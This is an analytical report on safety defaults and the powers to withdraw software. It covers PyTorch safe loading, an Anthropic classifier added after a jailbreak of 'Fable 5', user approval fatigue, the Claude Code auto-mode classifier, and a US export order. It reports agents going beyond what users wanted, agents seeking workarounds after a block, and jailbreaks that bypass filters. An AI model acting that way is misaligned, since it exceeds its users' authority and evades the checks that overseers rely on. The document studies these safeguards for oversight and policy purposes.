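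Customers often asked Lawrence why Microsoft did not remove ActiveX. He replied that anyone could disable it in a few seconds, but that many websites would then work badly or not at all.

### The filter on Fable 5

Anthropic's Fable 5 also returned with a stricter default after its suspension in June 2026. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

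The 99% figure is for one known technique, so that protection alone resembles an entry on a blocklist. The classifiers are meant to block clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of working exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a search for vulnerabilities that might be for defence. For broader protection, Anthropic also sets them to block requests that are probably harmless but slightly resemble these, which it calls a safety margin. Someone who finds a small gap in the filter will then usually get through only a request from this margin, which could do little damage.

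Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, but still expects people to find ways through it. A "universal" jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, would make the margin irrelevant. Nobody had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June.

The margin mostly inconveniences programmers doing legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging but did not publish a rate, so outsiders cannot weigh these errors against the 99%. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an account of the dispute, some users also complained that the model refused basic biology questions. The new classifier may not have caused those refusals, since it dealt with cybersecurity and Fable 5 already had filters for biological research.

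Anthropic's tests weaken the case for blocking this technique. Opus 4.8, the substitute model, could also find the vulnerabilities and write the demonstration, so a blocked user might get the same help from it if its safeguards allowed. The stricter filter makes more sense as a precaution against requests that only Fable 5 could fulfil.

### Model files that run code

PyTorch, a widely used program for building and running AI models, changed a default setting to protect people from dangerous files. It usually saves models in pickle, a Python format that can contain code as well as data, so anyone who loaded a saved model could unknowingly run whatever code its author had put there. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the developer mikaylagawarecki cited the case of an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance who had attacked large training runs, partly by hiding code in saved model files.

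Users could already prevent this with a setting called `weights_only`, which PyTorch 2.6 switched on by default on 29 January 2025. PyTorch (2025) described the change as an important security improvement that would break compatibility. With the setting on, the loading function can't import other code and runs only functions on an allowlist, mainly those needed to rebuild the weights. It can therefore block malicious code that a scanner wouldn't recognise.

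PyTorch's developers had displayed warnings about the change since version 2.4, but it still stopped some harmless files from loading, especially those containing a whole saved program structure as well as its weights. Users can add particular functions to the allowlist, or restore the old behaviour completely by adding `weights_only=False` to their code. Within two months, gimdonghui (2025) had restored the old behaviour in *Fix*, a patch to make a text-to-speech program compatible with PyTorch 2.6. Anyone who used the patched program lost the protection when it loaded a model, probably without knowing.

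The restricted loader also had faults. In April 2025, OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) recorded one that let a malicious file run code in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, even with `weights_only` on. Ji'an Zhou, who found it, noted in the advisory, reproduced in Docker's *CVE-2025-32434*, that people used this setting because PyTorch's documentation described it as safe. Version 2.6 had already fixed the fault, so it affected cautious people who had turned the setting on before it became the default.

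A second flaw affected the new default. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), a specially made file could corrupt the computer's memory and might then run code. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.10, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency knew of no attacks at the end of January 2026. But the Linux distribution Debian's security tracker page, *CVE-2026-24747*, lists its PyTorch 2.6 package as still vulnerable. A default depends on the code that enforces it, and fixes to that code can reach users as slowly as any other update.

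Safe loading protects the computer from the file but doesn't make the model itself safe. A model with a hidden backdoor can consist entirely of ordinary weights, which the restricted loader will accept.

PyTorch's developers tightened another default in 2026. PyTorch can download and run code from an online repository, and it used to display only a warning if the repository was unfamiliar. From version 2.11, according to the release notes in *pypi torch 2.11.0*, it asks for confirmation unless the repository is on a trusted list. This protects users only if they think about the request before they respond.

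### How often people approve

Several companies have measured how often people continue past a warning or approve a request:

| Warning or request | Share who continued or approved |
|---|---:|
| Malware and phishing warnings in Firefox and Chrome, 2013 | 9–23% |
| Firefox warnings about a site's security certificate, 2013 | 33% |
| Chrome warnings about a site's security certificate, 2013 | 70.2% |
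| Windows Vista requests to change the system, 2008 | 89% |
| The same requests after Vista's first service pack, 2008 | 91% |
| Claude Code requests to take an action, 2026 | 97% |

The browser figures come from *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), a study of more than 25 million warnings shown during people's everyday browsing. Most people heeded the malware warnings, which were rarely mistaken. Certificate warnings often had an innocent cause, such as a badly configured website. Chrome repeated certificate warnings on every visit, while Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to continue. This may partly explain why the figures for the two browsers differ. Akhawe and Felt found that people paid less attention to warnings they saw more often.

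Unclear wording made the Vista prompts worse. Fathi's *User Account Control* describes a laboratory study in which only 13% of participants could give specific details of why they were seeing a prompt. With new designs for Windows 7, 83% could give them.

Most of the actions an AI agent proposes are harmless, and a careful user would approve them, so a high approval rate alone does not prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who did not know which behaviour it was measuring (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic, 2026). Partway through a coding session, the experiment replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

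These testers may have been less careful than people working on their own projects, because they had nothing to lose in a test environment. In one of the laboratory studies that Akhawe and Felt reviewed, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through. But the test environment doesn't easily explain the decline during a session, since it stayed the same throughout.

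*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 working programmers who used coding agents, also suggests that approval becomes routine. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Reviewing the code does not make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code. Respondents who knew of security incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not, so publicity about incidents may not help much.

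*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, attributes repeated approval partly to fatigue and pressure to deliver work. A company should not treat a long record of approvals as evidence that its staff trust an agent.

### Allowlists and automatic checks in agents

Claude Code's original default was to ask before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Users who tired of the prompts could write rules allowing certain commands without one. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule. Many of these rules were far broader than they looked. For instance, a rule that allows any Python command allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or start other programs. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts switched off.

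*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how choosing "always allow" silently widens what the agent can do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make the effect of the command clear. Someone who approves `python3 setup.py`, for example, can't tell from the prompt what the script will do.

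An allowlist is safer if it covers only actions that can do little harm. Claude Code has a built-in list of tools that can read or search files but not change them. In auto mode, introduced in March 2026, Claude Code also lets the agent edit files within the project, where programmers can usually review and reverse the changes. A classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands and requests to outside services. In this mode, Claude Code ignores the user's broadest rules for allowing commands, since they would let the most dangerous ones skip the check.

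Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. People answer far fewer questions under the new default, but it appears to be stricter in practice. In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the 116 it missed, so 110 dangerous commands would have run under either system.

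Anthropic was testing its own product, and an earlier evaluation had worse results. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of these misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff.

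Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. At these rates, for every 100,000 actions, the classifier would stop 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones. Those mistakes are tolerable because a block doesn't end the session. Instead, Claude Code tells the agent to look for a safer method and continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user.

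When Internet Explorer blocked an ActiveX control, the page had to do without it, but an agent may look for another way to get the same result. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* noticed this when they refused a request. If they objected to the result itself, refusing one method was not enough to prevent it. Anthropic instructs its agent not to work around a block, but the classifier still has to recognise each new attempt.

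Reducing the number of approval prompts is not enough if the remaining ones cover the wrong actions. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) used simulations to test approval rules for payments and other actions by agents. A rule that required approval only for large payments failed every time an attacker split a payment into small ones, unless there was also a limit on the total. Prompts would also have been little use against the malicious ClawHub skills whose instructions persuaded people to install the malware themselves.

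### Who bears the cost, and who can undo the setting

Much of the burden of a stricter default falls on people who have done nothing wrong. In 2014 companies had to test their internal websites because other people's computers had outdated copies of Java. Programmers using Fable 5 now have harmless requests blocked because somebody else might misuse the model. The company that changes the default may lose some customers, but it avoids much of the work.

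A default can also lead developers to remove the cause of a risk. Vista displayed a prompt whenever a program requested administrator powers, which many programs did not need. Fathi reports that the number of different programs and tasks causing prompts fell from 775,312 in the first months to 168,149 by August 2008, as developers changed their software. Users approved nearly all the prompts, but they still benefited because fewer programs ran with full control of their computers. The PyTorch change may have a similar effect, since developers who save only the weights avoid the errors it causes.

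People can usually undo a default in software on their own computer. In 2014, Internet Explorer users could turn off its list of outdated controls with two commands and no administrator's password. PyTorch users can turn off restricted loading with one argument, and Claude Code users can leave auto mode by pressing two keys. An employer can limit this on machines it manages. Microsoft let administrators remove the "Run this time" button, and Anthropic lets them lock the permission mode for a whole organisation.

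Fable 5's users can't turn off its classifier, because it runs on Anthropic's servers. People who run an open-weight model themselves can leave out any filter supplied with it, but they have a reason to keep PyTorch's default restrictions on loading files, because these protect their own machines from malicious files.

People may switch off a protection that benefits them if it interrupts them too often. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because, according to Anthropic, constant permission requests were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. Requiring permission for more actions by default would probably have protected them less.

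## Who can order a withdrawal, and on what evidence

Microsoft decided which kill bits went into its updates, but anyone who administered a Windows computer could add or remove them. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, and its customers could not override the withdrawal.

### Microsoft's authority over the kill bit

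Other companies could ask Microsoft to block one of their own controls by sending its CLSID to the security response centre, or they could distribute the registry entry themselves. Microsoft explained that a kill bit worked no matter who set it, and that wider distribution protected more people. An administrator could reverse a block by subtracting 400 from the control's Compatibility Flags.

People could accept this arrangement because a mistaken kill bit did limited damage, since it left the control's files in place for other programs. Microsoft also announced blocks in public bulletins, so a developer could learn of a block and object. Customers were another check, because they might refuse an update that broke software they needed.

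Microsoft's instructions explained how to request a kill bit but not how to contest one. A developer that disagreed had to persuade Microsoft, which competed with some of the companies whose controls it could block. This defect was less serious because administrators could undo Microsoft's decisions.

### The Commerce Department's directive

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the June order in an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department can send such a letter privately and with immediate effect, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

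Anthropic now needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). US export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, so the requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

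Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

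The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick mentioned this risk in the letter. But the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he did not explain which intelligence uses the models made possible. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

It is doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it, because users receive answers, not the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought the department lacked this power.

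The government could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from the compiled version. Engineers can sometimes do that, yet the rules don't treat giving compiled software to a foreigner in the United States as an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests a different argument, that an answer useful for building a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not particular answers.

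Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never rule on the order. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cautioned against assuming that the government would lose, because courts give it some leeway on national security.

The department's first exemption, for trusted users of Mythos 5, also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The department then lifted the remaining controls, subject to conditions. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances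 changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

These terms go well beyond repairing one bypass. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to new models and significant computing power for their work. Some of this built on existing cooperation, so it is hard to tell how much Anthropic conceded because of the order.

Other developers also had reason to take notice. An executive order of 2 June had created a voluntary arrangement in which developers could give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the directive amounted to the compulsory clearance that the order had ruled out. In July, the department's export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route (S&P Global, 2026). That warning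 puts pressure on developers to take part, so the arrangement is not entirely voluntary.

### Powers in Europe and the American states

The European Union's AI Act provides for both withdrawal and recall. Article 3 defines withdrawal as a measure to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall applies to systems that organisations already have, and aims to return them to the provider, take them out of service or disable their use. Withdrawal in this narrow sense resembles delisting a plugin, while a recall can include revocation.

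Under Article 93, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to:

- meet its obligations under the Act
- reduce a risk, if an official evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU
- restrict, withdraw or recall the model

The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office can first hold a formal dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make the provider's promises binding instead of asking for a withdrawal.

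The Act's definitions refer to AI systems, not to the models inside them, so it is unclear what recalling a model would involve, especially if people have already downloaded its weights.

American state laws rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53 has required large developers since January 2026 to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 also requires annual independent audits from 2028. States can fine developers for breaking these rules, but none of the three laws appears to let an official order a model's withdrawal. The reports could still give federal officials evidence for a withdrawal order.

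### The dispute over the Amazon report

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the Amazon researchers' bypass of Fable 5 was, and about what had happened before the letter. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Rozenshtein presents this account alongside Anthropic's. In it, the bypass made a cyberweapon usable, and the government issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the controls on the company's response to the government's concerns.

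Anthropic said on the day of the order that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. By its account, someone had asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. After reviewing the report, Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested could also write the one demonstration of an attack.

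These tests are good evidence that the answers in the report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about the bypass itself, which someone might have used to get more from Fable 5. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said the bypass had not exposed those abilities, but it was judging its own product while customers could not use it.

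Kessler told the House committee that the government based the order on its evaluation of the risks. He named the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the body that assesses models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers had tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if officials were more worried about what the bypass might lead to than about what it had produced.

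A successful bypass alone hardly justifies withdrawal, because other leading models have also been bypassed. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April. Yet the US government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable abilities. The Cato Institute argues that if such restrictions were lawful and necessary, the government should have applied them to many more models.

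The unequal treatment also made people suspect that a grudge was behind the order. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new order. In Europe, some lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch". Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, rejects the idea that the order was aimed at Europe and thinks it may have reflected a legitimate security concern. Without the government's evidence, outsiders can't tell a real emergency from a pretext.

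There is still a good case for an emergency power. A bypass can spread online in hours, while consultation on a new rule takes months, and publishing the evidence too early could teach attackers the technique. Anthropic itself accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, written by a supporter of AI oversight, criticizes the use of export control, calling it the "least answerable instrument" available. The main disagreement is therefore about what evidence and review such an order should require.

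### A severity score for bypasses

A shared score could make some of this evidence easier to compare. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic set out levels for its draft scale, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times more serious than the last. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a rating system modelled on the one security researchers use for ordinary software flaws (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*).

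Suppose a tester finds wording that makes a hosted model reveal unknown flaws in software for hospital equipment. Anthropic's four criteria might apply as follows:

| Criterion | Facts in the invented case | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The model finds flaws that only top experts could otherwise find | High |
| Breadth | It works on several kinds of hospital software, but nothing else | Medium |
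| Ease of weaponization | It takes many attempts, and the user must still build the attack | Low |
| Discoverability | The search took months, and the tester told only the developer | Zero |

Anthropic adds the four scores to reach a provisional level. The final level can be higher, for example if a repair would take a long time, but never lower.

If somebody then posts the wording online, discoverability rises from zero to the maximum, although the model has not changed. If ordinary scanning tools can find the same flaws a year later, capability gain falls to zero and the bypass becomes CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic makes the same point with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. Finding it before anyone else in December 2021 would have given an attacker a great advantage, but every scanner now detects it.

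The Amazon finding would presumably score zero for capability gain, and so be CJS-0, going by Anthropic's account of its tests. Comparing a model with those already available is sensible in principle, but it makes the result depend heavily on who decides what other tools can do. A developer has an interest in finding that its rivals' models are just as capable. The comparison could also let the accepted level of danger rise as models improve.

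CNAS recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a permanent process to reproduce reported bypasses and test them on other companies' models. CNAS's proposed criteria include whether a bypass works only for a single answer or throughout a long task by an agent, a distinction that Anthropic's scale does not score separately. The government would then match its response to the risk, with options including a repair, identity checks or a complete end to public access. In the hospital case, identity checks might be enough while the technique was secret, but if it were published, that could justify a suspension until the developer had repaired the safeguard.

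### Acting too late and withdrawing too much

Officials must often decide before they know whether a fault is serious. A low probability that it is serious can justify some action, but not necessarily a suspension. Suppose a serious fault would cause 100 units of harm if nobody acted. A suspension would prevent all of that harm but cause 10 units through lost use. A filter would prevent 90% of the harm but cause 1 unit itself. If p is the probability that the fault is serious, the expected harm is 100p for doing nothing, 10 for a suspension and 1 + 10p for a filter.

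| Probability that the fault is serious | Do nothing | Add a filter | Suspend the model |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 10 |
| 20% | 20.0 | 3.0 | 10 |
| 95% | 95.0 | 10.5 | 10 |

The filter is the best choice over most of this range, but it may not exist yet. Anthropic, for example, trained its new classifier during the suspension. A short suspension can therefore be reasonable while the developer builds a filter, even if a permanent suspension would not be. Real decisions are harder because the two sides may disagree about every number, as they did over Fable 5.

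Late action leaves users exposed, as they were during the sixteen months or so that Microsoft took to block the faulty video control. But withdrawing a useful model can also weaken security, because network defenders lose it too. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the loss of the two models stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies.

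CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that excessive controls push customers toward foreign alternatives and encourage other countries to develop them. Some customers might switch to open-weight models for the same reason, and a withdrawal order could do much less about those models if they later proved dangerous.

### Notice, appeal and reinstatement

Before an ordinary withdrawal, an authority should tell the developer what it has found and allow time for a reply or a repair. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, asked whether the department had done this for Anthropic. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they also asked whether it had followed the public notice and interagency consultation process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies. Kessler confirmed in July that no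 other agency had conducted a review and said that the law did not require one for the kind of letter the department had issued.

An authority that has no time for a hearing before an emergency withdrawal can still hold one afterwards. EU product-safety rules, which the AI Act extends to providers of general-purpose models, normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts. In urgent cases the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the decision.

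Appeals should be heard by someone who did not give the order and who can see any secret evidence. This is difficult to arrange under American export law, because the 2018 Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual procedure for challenging a federal agency in court. Customers may also need a right to appeal, since Anthropic chose to comply and negotiate, and a customer sued instead.

Customers need a public notice too, even if the technical evidence stays secret. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for suspended models in internal tools, automatic fallbacks and services from other suppliers. Companies can do this faster if the notice names every affected model and states whether the restriction applies to all users.

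The authority should state in advance what the developer has to prove for reinstatement and who will test it. In the Fable 5 case, the test might have been whether independent researchers could still use the reported bypass to get dangerous help that other models would not provide. A suspension should also expire after a fixed period unless the authority produces evidence for renewal. Otherwise, the developer may have to accept unrelated conditions to get its model back.

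Published standards would help developers prepare and let outsiders judge whether the government treats companies equally. But *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August that the White House had announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced models and was not releasing it publicly.
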